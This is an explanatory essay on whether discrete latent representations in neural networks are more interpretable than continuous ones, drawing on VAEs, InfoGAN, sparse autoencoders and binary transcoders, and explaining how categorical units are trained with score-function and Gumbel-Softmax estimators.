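# Whether discrete latent representations are more interpretable than continuous ones

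## What are discrete and continuous latents, and what makes one interpretable?

A neural network's latent representation is the set of internal values it computes from an input, such as an image, and uses to produce an output, such as a label or caption. Each value is called a latent unit, or latent for short. These values usually form a dense continuous vector, which is a list of real numbers that are mostly non-zero for every input. Someone who looks at the vector (0.8, −1.3, 0.4, 2.1) learns very little about the image it represents.

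A discrete latent takes one of finitely many values, and many machine learning researchers consider such latents easier to understand. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, write that discrete representations are "often more interpretable" than continuous ones, citing one earlier paper. Whether they are right depends on what "discrete" and "interpretable" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

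MNIST is a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. The identity of a digit is naturally categorical, because there are ten options and their numerical order has no bearing on their shapes. Slant is naturally continuous, since a 7 can lean by any angle and a small change of angle makes a small change to the image.

### Latents in a variational autoencoder

Both kinds of latent can sit side by side in a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It consists of two networks that train together. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a probability distribution over the latents z. The decoder takes values of z and outputs a distribution over images. In the standard continuous version the encoder outputs two numbers for each latent, a mean μ and a spread σ, and the latent's value is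 μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, p(x|z) is the decoder's, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution that the latents should resemble (usually a standard normal for each one). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution departs from the prior.

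The penalty discourages latents from carrying information about the image. For one Gaussian latent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the latent is noise and carries no information about the image. For a latent to track slant, μ has to change with the slant and σ has to stay small. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, for example, the penalty is about 2.25 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

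A categorical unit takes exactly one of K values with no built-in order. It is usually written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 elsewhere, so a ten-way unit with the value "7" becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) if the positions run from 0 to 9. Using the plain number 7 would place the value closer to 8 than to 1, implying an order that the categories lack, whereas any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart. If the prior treats the ten values as equally likely, a confident choice among them carries log 10, or about 2.30 nats, nearly the same as the slant latent above. The ten-way unit can carry no more than that, while a continuous latent can carry more and more as its spread shrinks.

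Jang and colleagues treat the one-hot vectors as the corners of a simplex, the set of all lists of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. (For K = 3 the simplex is a triangle.) During training, they replace each one-hot vector with a relaxed unit, a point between the corners such as (0.02, 0.05, 0.93), because gradients cannot pass through a discrete choice. A setting called the temperature controls how close this point lies to a corner.

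The two kinds of latent also describe data differently. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) interprets a discrete latent as clustering the data and a continuous one as reducing its dimensionality. According to *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019), with a Gaussian decoder, a discrete latent yields a finite mixture of Gaussians, while a continuous latent yields an infinite mixture, which is potentially more powerful. Designers can make up for this by using more discrete units. In one of their MNIST experiments, Jang and colleagues used 20 categorical units. Each had only ten values, but together they allowed 10²⁰ codes, too many for anyone to read through.

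Dupont (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, built the VAE that fits the digit example most closely. It has one ten-way categorical unit (in relaxed form) and ten continuous latents, and Dupont trained it on MNIST without labels. The categorical unit came to encode digit type, and continuous latents came to encode slant, width and stroke thickness. When Dupont fixed the categorical unit and sampled the continuous latents at random, the decoder produced varied drawings of the same digit, though it sometimes confused similar shapes such as 5 and 8. The division was less clear on photographs of faces, where the ten-way unit came to encode facial identity, which Dupont concedes is not necessarily a discrete factor.

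### Discrete, sparse and axis-aligned

The word "discrete" is often used for three different properties of a code. A code is discrete if each unit has finitely many possible values. It is sparse if only a few units are active (non-zero) for any one input. It is axis-aligned if single units, rather than mixtures of them, carry meaning. Each property can occur without the other two, as these invented codes for the same left-leaning 7 show.

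| Code | Vector for the 7 | Discrete | Sparse | Axis-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four two-valued units; each digit has an arbitrary pattern of signs | (+1, −1, −1, +1) | yes | no | no |
| Eight units of any positive strength; the third fires for left-leaning 7s and also for wide 0s | (0, 0, 1.37, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | no | yes | no |
| Slant, width and stroke thickness, one unit each | (−1.20, 0.31, 0.85) | no | no | yes |
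| One-hot digit identity | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | yes | yes | yes |

Sparsity and axis-alignment are properties of the whole code. A single vector can illustrate them, but confirming them requires knowing how the units behave on other images too. Nobody can say what the first sign in the sign code means, because it is positive for an arbitrary handful of digits. The slant-width-thickness code is readable even though it is continuous, but it is easy to make unreadable. If we replace slant s and width w with (s + w)/√2 and (s − w)/√2, the vector becomes (−0.63, −1.07, 0.85). No information is lost, since a decoder can undo the change exactly, but neither of the first two units now has a simple name.

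The one-hot code is discrete, sparse and aligned with digit identity, which is probably why people confuse the three properties. The format guarantees only the first two. A ten-way unit is always discrete, and its one-hot form always has a single non-zero entry, but its values need not correspond to digits. Training could just as easily assign one value to upright 4s and 9s and another to slanted ones. An experiment that compares a one-hot code whose values match the digits with a dense vector therefore changes all three properties at once, so if the one-hot code does better, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

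Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce sparse and axis-aligned units without making their strengths discrete. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's hidden vector as a sum of a few learned directions, each with a continuous strength. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes the problem these networks are meant to solve, in which a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts and a single concept often spreads over many neurons. Some versions fix the number of active units per input, but the strength of each active unit can still be any positive number.

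### Four tests of interpretability

Researchers call a unit interpretable on the strength of at least four different tests.

The weakest is naming, which requires only that a person can give the unit a short description. In a VAE, researchers vary one latent while holding the others fixed, then use the decoder's images to choose a label such as "stroke thickness". In a language model, they collect the texts on which a unit fires (takes a value above zero) most strongly, and a person or another language model writes the description. Sparse autoencoders usually have too many units to describe by hand; *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated descriptions fail, gives a range of 16,384 to 262,144 per autoencoder. A categorical unit needs a name for each of its K values, and in an unsupervised model the numbering is arbitrary, so position 7 need not correspond to the digit 7.

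A stricter test is whether someone who knows only a unit's name can predict when it will fire on new inputs. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, required that a neuron fire on all the strings its description covers and on no others. They tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, sampled from the small group that GPT-4's own scoring rated best. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test strings their descriptions covered, and only half of the strings they fired on matched the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

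GPT-4's scoring missed these failures because it used ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001", these samples would rarely reveal the error because random text seldom contains "2001". Huang and colleagues found such errors by writing test sentences for everything the descriptions covered.

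A third kind of evidence is a match between a unit and a known factor, which requires data whose factors are already labeled. A unit matches a factor if it changes with that factor and stays the same when the others change. Dupont defines a disentangled unit this way, and several metrics measure how well units meet this definition. MNIST has labels for digit identity but not slant, so a claim that a categorical unit matches identity can be checked against the labels, while a claim that a latent represents slant depends on people looking at pictures.

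The last test is to change the unit and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the unit's name predicts. If a ten-way unit stands for digit identity, then switching it from "7" to "2" while holding the slant latent fixed should make the decoder draw a 2 with the same lean. For language models, Huang and colleagues propose prompts such as "The year after Y is", where the right answer depends on the concept the neuron is said to represent. They run the model on one year, replace a single neuron's value with the value it takes for another year, and check whether the answer changes to match. This distinguishes information the model uses from information it only encodes. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied.

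A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another, as one did in Arad and colleagues' work on Google's Gemma-2 models. The unit's learned direction points towards variants of the word "primary" in the model's vocabulary, and 82% of the tokens that activate it most strongly are among those variants, so it is easy to name and the name fits its inputs well. Yet when they amplified the unit, the probability that the model would write "primary" barely changed (their score for this effect was 5 × 10⁻⁶, against 0.81 for a unit about hair that did steer the text). Under the name "primary", then, the unit fails the intervention test. With enough amplification, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A more careful name, such as "the last word was *primary*", would have predicted this rather well, which suggests that some failures are due to the description rather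 than the unit.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 units from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and found that the units that track the input well are rarely the ones that push the output in a readable direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, report that input meaning differs from output effect in 70.7% of the units that have a reliable description of both. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each active unit in many contexts and rarely saw one consistent effect, even when the unit was readable and causally relevant.

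A unit's readable name can also be wrong about which inputs activate the unit. *DECODE* describes feature absorption, in which a unit seems to track a concept but doesn't fire on some arbitrary instances of it, and a different unit fires on those. This is hard to notice because each unit looks fine when a researcher inspects it alone.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that separate evidence is needed for claims about a unit's description, its predictive value, its role in the model's computation and its use for control. If a unit's label rests only on hand-picked examples that activate it, the survey considers even the description weakly supported.

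Most of this evidence comes from neurons and sparse autoencoders, whose units have continuous activations, but discrete latents can fail in the same ways. In a VAE with both kinds of latent, a ten-way discrete unit could match digit identity perfectly while the continuous latents also carried enough of the digit's shape that the decoder ignored the unit. The unit would pass the tests of naming, prediction and matching a known factor, but switching it from "7" to "2" would still produce an image of a 7.

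## Why are discrete latents thought to be more interpretable?

Jang and colleagues make the claim in passing, in the introduction to a paper about training methods. They cite *InfoGAN*, by Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in support. Their own experiments compare ways of training discrete units by how well the models fit MNIST and how fast they train, but none measures whether people can understand the units.

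### What InfoGAN showed

InfoGAN is a variant of the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. Chen and colleagues split the generator's input into plain noise z and a short code c, which they hoped would control recognisable features of the image. An ordinary GAN gives the generator no reason to use c, so they added a third network, Q, which guesses the code from the finished image, and they rewarded the generator when Q guessed well. The reward is

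$$L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\,|\,G(z,c))] + H(c)$$

where G(z,c) is the generated image and H(c) is the entropy of the code, about 2.30 nats for ten equally likely values. L_I is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the image, meaning how much the image reveals about the code. For a categorical code it reaches H(c) only if Q guesses correctly every time, with full confidence. On MNIST it quickly rose to about 2.30.

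To separate digit shape from style in MNIST images, Chen and colleagues gave the generator one ten-way categorical code, two continuous codes between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. The categorical code came to control digit type, although the model was trained without labels. When they matched each of its ten values to a digit, the code classified the images with a 5% error rate. One continuous code came to control rotation and the other width, and both still had sensible effects at −2 and 2, outside the training range.

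Chen and colleagues call both kinds of code interpretable and never compare them. Their evidence wouldn't allow a comparison anyway, since they report an error rate for the categorical code and only pictures for the continuous ones. They also used continuous codes alone on a dataset of 3D faces, and found codes for pose, elevation, lighting and face width. (For each of these they show the best of five training runs, so the pictures probably flatter the method.)

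Two other results in the paper make it awkward to cite for the benefits of discreteness. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with the same ten-way code but no mutual-information reward, and found that changing the code had "no clear meaning", so a discrete format was not enough to make the code readable. For photographs of celebrities, they used ten ten-way codes and no continuous ones. One code captured the direction in which a face points, but it had to cut a continuous range into steps. Another ran roughly from less hair to more. People can name these codes, but the steps come from the format of the code rather than from anything about faces.

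I think the paper supports the weaker claim that discrete or continuous codes can be interpretable if training forces the generator to use them.

### Later versions of the claim

Later papers give various reasons for the claim, but few test it. Fostiropoulos (2020), in *Depthwise Discrete Representation Learning*, writes that discrete representations are "much more intuitive for humans" because people have a discrete view of the world and treat language and symbolic reasoning as discrete. He cites no source for this, and his experiments measure how accurately a model reconstructs its inputs.

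Li, Mamouei and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions*, give a more specific reason. They predict heart failure from British health records, using both human-defined concepts and on-or-off latents that the model learns. They argue that nobody knows in advance which real-world concept a continuous value corresponds to, and that discrete latents sort patients into fewer and more interpretable groups. The first argument seems weak to me, because nobody knows in advance what "latent 4 is on" means either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that discrete latents may lose information, and they found only a small loss in accuracy, but they did not run a similar test of whether interpretability improved.

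*Emergence of Machine Language* (2022) comes closer to a test. It reports that editing a model's discrete symbols changes the concept they represent. However, it contrasts a "low-dimensional and decoupled" discrete code with high-dimensional, coupled continuous features, so any advantage could come from the lower dimensionality or the decoupling rather than from discreteness. Editing InfoGAN's continuous codes also changed the image in predictable ways.

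Both the abstract and the introduction of Friede's doctoral thesis, *Exploring Discrete Representations in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2023), repeat the claim that discrete latents are more interpretable, though Friede concedes that the reasons for the benefits of discrete latents "remain unclear". *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) trains language models to reason in discrete latent tokens. Its evidence for interpretability is a set of case studies in which a second network translates the tokens into text.

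The citations therefore add little to what Chen and colleagues found in 2016. The arguments for the claim are stronger than the citations, though each needs an extra premise that often goes unstated. One argument is mathematical. According to *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026), data typically don't determine the scale of a continuous latent, which can be stretched arbitrarily, whereas in some discrete models they determine everything about the latents except their order. The other arguments are about what a person can do with a code once a model has learned it.

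### A list that someone can read

A researcher can use a discrete latent with ten possible values to sort a dataset into ten groups and look through each one. A continuous latent has no short list of values to sort by, and Friede argues that a continuous vector is hard to interpret beyond its immediate neighbours.

A list of discrete codes helps with interpretation only if each code groups similar inputs and there are few enough codes for a person to read through. These requirements conflict because unrelated inputs are more likely to share a code when there are few of them, and separating those inputs makes the list longer.

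Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, illustrate the trade-off. They compress each of 127,600 news articles into 16 bits, with about six bits on per article. Sixteen bits are few enough to study one at a time, but each is on for 34% to 40% of the articles, so naming a bit means finding what some 43,000 to 50,000 articles have in common. The complete 16-bit patterns, which Iacus and Qi call profiles, are shared by much smaller groups of articles, but there are 12,174 profiles, 4,445 of which occur only once. Reading all the profiles at a minute each would take about 200 hours.

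This is more manageable than it sounds, because 422 profiles cover half the articles. But the profiles depend partly on the random starting point of training, so a second run could produce a partly different list. Iacus and Qi don't present the profiles as a unique taxonomy, and they say people have to work out what a bit means by reading the documents it selects. Since training targets about six active bits per article, a bit may be off partly because others are on, in which case its meaning depends on those other bits.

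Experiments can measure most of the properties thought to make discrete latents interpretable. A researcher can show people a random sample of the inputs that share a code and ask whether one description fits them all, or retrain the model and count how many of the same groups reappear. The number of groups is easy to count, but someone has to consider whether people could review that many. Li and colleagues note that n binary latents allow up to 2ⁿ patient groups, and they suggest keeping n small. But they tune n by the model's performance, which doesn't guarantee that a doctor could review all the groups.

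### Units that are on or off

A continuous unit is hard to name if what it responds to depends on how strongly it fires. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes this problem in sparse autoencoders and similar networks. In one example from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, a unit seems to fire inside the documentation text of Python code across the top 70% of its range, but in all sorts of contexts at lower strengths. A name that fits the strong activations is therefore wrong about the weak ones. Another worry is leakage, where a unit's exact strength carries information beyond the concept it is said to stand for.

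An on-or-off unit has no weak activations or differences in strength to explain, so Quirke and colleagues tested whether such units are easier to describe. Their main comparison used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a model component's output from its input. They trained a standard version with continuous strengths and a binary version in which every active unit has the value 1, then compared them with the same number of active units per token. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each sampled unit from 40 example passages, then used it to predict whether a highlighted token in a new passage had activated the unit.

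Quirke and colleagues found that the binary units scored as well as the continuous ones or better in every layer they tested. But when they weighted each unit's score by how often it fires, the continuous units scored slightly higher, because the binary version had more units that fire extremely often, and these tended to be hard to describe. One binary unit fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous unit in the layer they examined fired on more than 10%.

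Weighting units by how often they fire can change the average score a lot. Suppose nine units each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while a tenth fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.86, but the weighted average is about 0.51, because nearly all the firing comes from the tenth unit. The plain average is more useful for browsing a catalogue of units, and the weighted average is more useful for explaining what is active on a given token.

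Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from the weak activations moved into the very frequent units. If so, making units binary moves the unreadable part of the code but doesn't remove it. The binary version also harmed the language model's predictions more when they substituted it for the original component.

On-or-off units still have thresholds, but the training method sets them, so the reader doesn't have to. In Quirke and colleagues' networks, a unit is on if it is among the k strongest for that token and its value is positive. In Iacus and Qi's networks, a bit is on if its probability exceeds 0.5. A unit for "leans left" in a model of handwritten digits has to switch at some angle, so two 7s that differ by one degree can get different values, and 7s that lean by one degree and by thirty can get the same value.

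A boundary like this looks arbitrary if the data have no gap there. *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* (2025) describes such a case: a VAE's latents for users varied along a few continuous axes, with only weak clusters, which suggested that discrete user types would be a poor description. (The usual VAE prior itself favours one smooth cloud, so this is weaker evidence about the users than it might appear.)

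Researchers can check whether the data thin out near the boundary between two categories and whether the model's behaviour changes there. If neither happens, the boundary is a convention rather than a discovery about the data. Conventions can still be useful, like the temperature doctors use to define a fever, but readers need to know that the category is based on one.

### The same symbol in two inputs

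Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, argues that discrete symbols make claims of similarity testable. If two video clips both get symbol 5, this implies they are alike in whatever respect the symbol tracks, and a statistical test can refute that. Liu argues that continuous vectors need additional machinery to support such a claim. This is true in that two real-valued vectors are almost never identical, so someone has to choose a measure of distance and a cutoff. But a method for producing symbols involves similar choices, including how many symbols to allow.

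Liu tried the idea on V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the internal representation of hidden parts of a clip. Liu kept the model frozen and trained a codebook, a list of eight vectors, on its output. The model produces 1,568 vectors for each clip. Each vector gets the number of the nearest codebook entry, and the most common number becomes the clip's symbol. Liu used about ten clips for each of five actions.

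| Action | Symbol 5 | Symbol 4 | Symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| High jump | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bowling | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Flying a kite | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Marching | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Symbol 5 is the most common symbol for every action, so archers, high jumpers and most marchers are grouped together. Liu thinks this is because V-JEPA 2 represents the actions as graded variations on a common core, but acknowledges that eight symbols may be too few to separate them. If V-JEPA 2 does represent the actions this way, the eight symbols are a crude summary of something continuous, but if eight symbols are too few, a larger codebook would reveal categories that this one missed.

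Liu reports that the symbols differ between actions in all three pairs tested, with p-values of about 10⁻⁴ or lower. I don't think the data support this. As Liu acknowledges, the tests treat parts of the same clip as independent observations, when the effective sample size is closer to the number of clips. With ten clips per action, bowling differs from archery by a single clip, and a chi-squared test on the clip counts gives a p-value of about 0.3. Even for marching and archery, the pair with the largest difference, the p-value is about 0.2. The symbols did yield a testable claim, but the sample was too small to test it.

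Even a real difference would not establish what the symbols mean. Liu wanted to contrast the grips used in archery and bowling, but the backgrounds also differ, since archery takes place outdoors and bowling in a bowling lane. Liu also says that symbol 5 has no intrinsic meaning and that the codebook may have drawn boundaries through a smooth distribution. Liu proposes further experiments with larger codebooks, tests that shuffle the action labels, videos that vary one physical property at a time, and a search for clusters in the vectors before the codebook divides them.

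### A complete record

Liu also argues that when information has to pass through a sequence of symbols, the sequence is a complete record of what got through. A choice among eight symbols carries at most three bits, so it can't convey anything beyond which symbol was chosen. This is an advantage over a continuous bottleneck, but only when information can reach the output solely through the symbols.

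Discrete latents are often an incomplete record of the information a model uses. InfoGAN's generator also receives noise and continuous codes. Li and colleagues' predictor uses human-defined concepts as well as the discrete latents. Quirke and colleagues' transcoders have a skip connection, a direct linear path from input to output that bypasses the on-or-off units. In Liu's experiment, V-JEPA 2 doesn't use the symbols at all, because the codebook produces them from the model's output. The symbols record how the codebook sorted that output, but they can't show which parts of it V-JEPA 2 relies on. Anyone with a model's architecture can check whether the record is complete by tracing the connections, without running an experiment.

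A complete record isn't necessarily one that people can read. A single clip in Liu's experiment yields 1,568 symbols, and few people would learn much from reading them in order. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, the network that translates the latent tokens into text sometimes outputs "Ethan" where the problem has "Eliza", or "miles" instead of "meters". The paper treats these errors as trivial because the mathematical steps and final answers are correct. But the errors show that the translator can add content of its own, and a reader who sees only fluent text can't tell how much else it added.

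Liu raises the same concern about networks that translate continuous vectors, and argues that a network restricted to symbols has less room to substitute its own assumptions, though it may still have plenty. One could test this by giving the translator tokens from a different problem, or tokens in scrambled order, and seeing whether it still produces a plausible solution to the original problem.

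## How are categorical units trained with gradients?

InfoGAN's ten-way code caused no special difficulty in training because it was drawn at random from a fixed distribution and fed to the generator, so no network had to learn how to choose it. In a VAE, the encoder has to learn which value of a categorical unit suits each image. Like other neural networks, it learns by gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates how much the loss (the number that training reduces) would change if each parameter changed slightly, and gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

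A categorical unit interrupts this calculation. The encoder outputs a score s_i for each of the K values, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, π_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). The model then picks a value. Suppose the probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model picks the most likely value, an operation called argmax. The output is (1, 0, 0). If the first probability rises to 0.61, the output is still (1, 0, 0), so the derivative is zero. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution* that the derivative of argmax is zero everywhere except at ties, where it is undefined. Picking the value at random doesn't help, since for any fixed random number the output is still a step function of the probabilities.

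The average loss over all the possible picks, however, does change smoothly. If f(z) is the loss when the unit takes the value z, the average is Σ_i π_i f(i). Its gradient is easy to write down, but computing it exactly means running the decoder once for each value. Maddison and colleagues say this is always the better choice when it is feasible. With 20 ten-way units it would take 10²⁰ runs, and even a single unit can be slow. Jang and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 100 labeled images and 50,000 unlabeled ones. Estimating the gradient from one sampled value gave nearly the same accuracy as summing over all ten (92.4% against 92.6%) and ran twice as fast. With 100 classes it ran 9.9 times as fast.

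### The score-function estimator

The oldest way to estimate the gradient from a single draw is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It relies on the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \sum_i f(i)\,\nabla \pi_i = \mathbb{E}[f(z)\,\nabla \log \pi_z]$$

The model draws a value z, computes the loss, and multiplies the loss by the gradient of z's log-probability. This product is an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning it equals the true gradient on average. The method also works for losses that have no derivative, because it uses only the loss's value.

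Its weakness is high variance. Suppose a unit has probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and its three values lead to losses of 100, 98 and 103. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the first score is 0.18. A single draw gives an estimate of 40, −58.8 or −61.8, depending on which value is drawn. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average to 0.18, but you would need to average more than 70,000 draws to bring the typical error down to the size of the derivative itself.

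Most of this noise arises because all three losses are close to 100. If we subtract 100 from each loss, the possible estimates become 0, 1.2 and −1.8. Their average is still 0.18, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. About 22 draws are now enough. The number we subtract is called a baseline, and much of the research on score-function estimators is about finding good ones. For example, NVIL trains a second network to predict the loss, while MuProp uses a linear approximation of the loss around the unit's average value.

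### The Gumbel-Max trick

VAEs with continuous latents don't need any of this. The noise ε in a Gaussian latent, μ + σε, doesn't depend on the encoder, so for a given ε the latent's derivative with respect to μ is 1. Separating the noise from the parameters in this way is called the reparameterization trick.

The Gumbel-Max trick makes the same separation for a categorical unit. It adds independent noise g_i to each log-probability and picks the largest total:

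$$z = \arg\max_i\,(\log \pi_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

where each u_i is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Noise of this form has a Gumbel distribution, and it gives each value exactly the right probability of winning.

To see why, let E_i = −log u_i. This is an exponential random variable, the kind that describes the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate. Then log π_i + g_i = −log(E_i/π_i), so the largest noisy log-probability belongs to the shortest waiting time E_i/π_i. Dividing by π_i gives an event that happens at rate π_i, so the trick amounts to a race in which more probable values tend to finish sooner. The chance that value i finishes first is

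$$\int_0^\infty \pi_i e^{-\pi_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-\pi_j t}\,dt = \pi_i \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,dt = \pi_i$$

The first factor in the integral is the density for i finishing at time t, and the product is the probability that all the others take longer. The exponents add up to −t because the probabilities sum to 1.

The probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) have logarithms of about (−0.51, −1.20, −2.30). If the noise is (0.2, 1.1, −0.3), the totals are (−0.31, −0.10, −2.60). The second value has the largest total and is selected, although it was half as likely as the first.

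### From a hard choice to a soft one

The Gumbel-Max trick moves the randomness out of the way, but it still ends in an argmax. Jang and colleagues replaced the argmax with a softmax at temperature τ:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The result is a relaxed unit, which changes smoothly with the probabilities. Maddison and colleagues arrived at the same distribution independently and called it the Concrete distribution, while Jang and colleagues called it the Gumbel-Softmax.

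Even a low temperature may not produce a one-hot vector. With the noise in the example above, the relaxed unit is about (0.43, 0.53, 0.04) at τ = 1, (0.40, 0.60, 0.00) at τ = 0.5 and (0.11, 0.89, 0.00) at τ = 0.1. How close the sample gets to one-hot depends on the gap between the two largest totals. Here the gap is only 0.21, so the largest entry doesn't reach 0.99 until the temperature falls to about 0.045. Near-ties like this are fairly common. For a two-way unit whose values are equally likely, about 23% of samples have no entry above 0.99 at τ = 0.1, and about 82% have none at τ = 0.5.

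Maddison and colleagues proved that rounding a relaxed unit to the nearest one-hot vector recovers the right probabilities at any temperature, because the softmax keeps the noisy totals in the same order. A model trained with relaxed units can therefore switch to categorical ones afterwards without changing any parameters.

The second property concerns where the samples fall. The density of a relaxed unit with n values is

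$$p(y) = (n-1)!\,\tau^{\,n-1} \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_k\, y_k^{-\tau-1}}{\sum_{i} \pi_i\, y_i^{-\tau}}$$

and it is log-convex when τ ≤ 1/(n−1). This means that the logarithm of the density curves upwards, so the density can't have a peak in the interior of the simplex, away from its corners and edges. A two-way unit with equal probabilities makes this easy to picture. At τ = 1, its first entry is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Above τ = 1, the samples pile up around one half, and below it they pile up at the two ends.

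Maddison and colleagues wanted to avoid interior peaks because a real number can carry more information than a choice among n values. If a unit can reliably produce 0.37 when the model needs it, the unit is effectively a continuous latent, and rounding it destroys information that the decoder has learned to use. In their experiment with two-way units, the model did worse after rounding if it had trained at too high a temperature. Anyone who wants to interpret the one-hot values should check for this by running the trained model with relaxed units, then with one-hot units, and comparing the losses, which takes little compute.

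The temperature limit of 1/(n−1) turned out to be stricter than necessary. For four-way units the limit is 1/3, but the best temperature in their tests was 1. For eight-way units the limit is 1/7, and the best temperature was 2/3. They recommend starting near 2/3 and adjusting.

### Choosing the temperature

A relaxed unit gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss on relaxed samples, whereas the goal is to lower the average loss on one-hot samples. Lowering the temperature makes these two losses more similar but also makes the gradient noisier.

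Both effects can be calculated for a two-way unit with equally likely values, where the loss is the first entry of the unit's vector. The average loss is the first probability, and its derivative with respect to the first score is exactly 0.25. The relaxed unit estimates this derivative as y(1−y)/τ, where y is the first entry of its vector.

| Temperature | Average estimate (true value 0.25) | Standard deviation of one estimate |
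|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.03 |

At τ = 1 the estimates vary little but are a third too small. At τ = 0.01 they are correct on average, but almost all are close to zero, and the average depends on rare near-ties that give values as high as 25. A model that trains on a few draws at a time will usually get no useful gradient and occasionally a very large one.

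*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for a different relaxation, which turns Gaussian noise into a nearly one-hot vector over several steps. As the last step becomes sharper, the gradient for almost any given noise shrinks to zero, so the trade-off is not specific to Gumbel noise.

Jang and colleagues handled the trade-off by annealing, or lowering the temperature during training. For their VAE they used τ = max(0.5, exp(−rt)), where t is the number of training steps and r is either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. The temperature starts at 1 and reaches its floor of 0.5 after about 69,000 or 6,900 steps, respectively. They report that a variety of schedules worked well. The floor is well above 1/9, the highest temperature at which log-convexity is guaranteed for their ten-way units, so the decoder trained on vectors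 that were often far from one-hot. They switched to one-hot vectors for evaluation.

The model can also learn the temperature. Jang and colleagues interpret this as a form of entropy regularization, in which training adjusts how concentrated each sample is on a single category.

Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed throughout training and did not find that annealing or automatic tuning was important. Jang and colleagues also used a fixed temperature (τ = 1) when predicting the bottom half of a digit from the top half, and annealed only for VAEs. The two groups trained VAEs with different objectives. Jang and colleagues kept the categorical version of the Kullback–Leibler penalty while feeding relaxed samples through the model, and they acknowledge that the objective is then no longer a valid bound on the likelihood of the data. Maddison and colleagues instead used the density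 of the relaxed units, which gives a valid bound for the relaxed model at any temperature. Annealing may matter more with the first objective because it reduces the mismatch between the categorical penalty and the relaxed samples, though neither paper tests this.

The second objective also lets the encoder and the prior have different temperatures. Maddison and colleagues found that this improved results "quite dramatically". For eight-way units, the best values were 2/3 for the encoder and 2/5 for the prior.

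### Straight-through estimators

Some models can't use a relaxed unit because they need a discrete choice. A program playing a board game has to make one move, not a mixture of several, and a parser has to produce a whole parse tree. For these cases, Jang and colleagues propose a straight-through version of their method. The unit takes its one-hot value in the forward pass, when the model computes its loss, and its relaxed value in the backward pass, when the model computes gradients. With the noise from the earlier example, the decoder would receive (0, 1, 0), but the gradient would flow back through (0.43, 0.53, 0.04).

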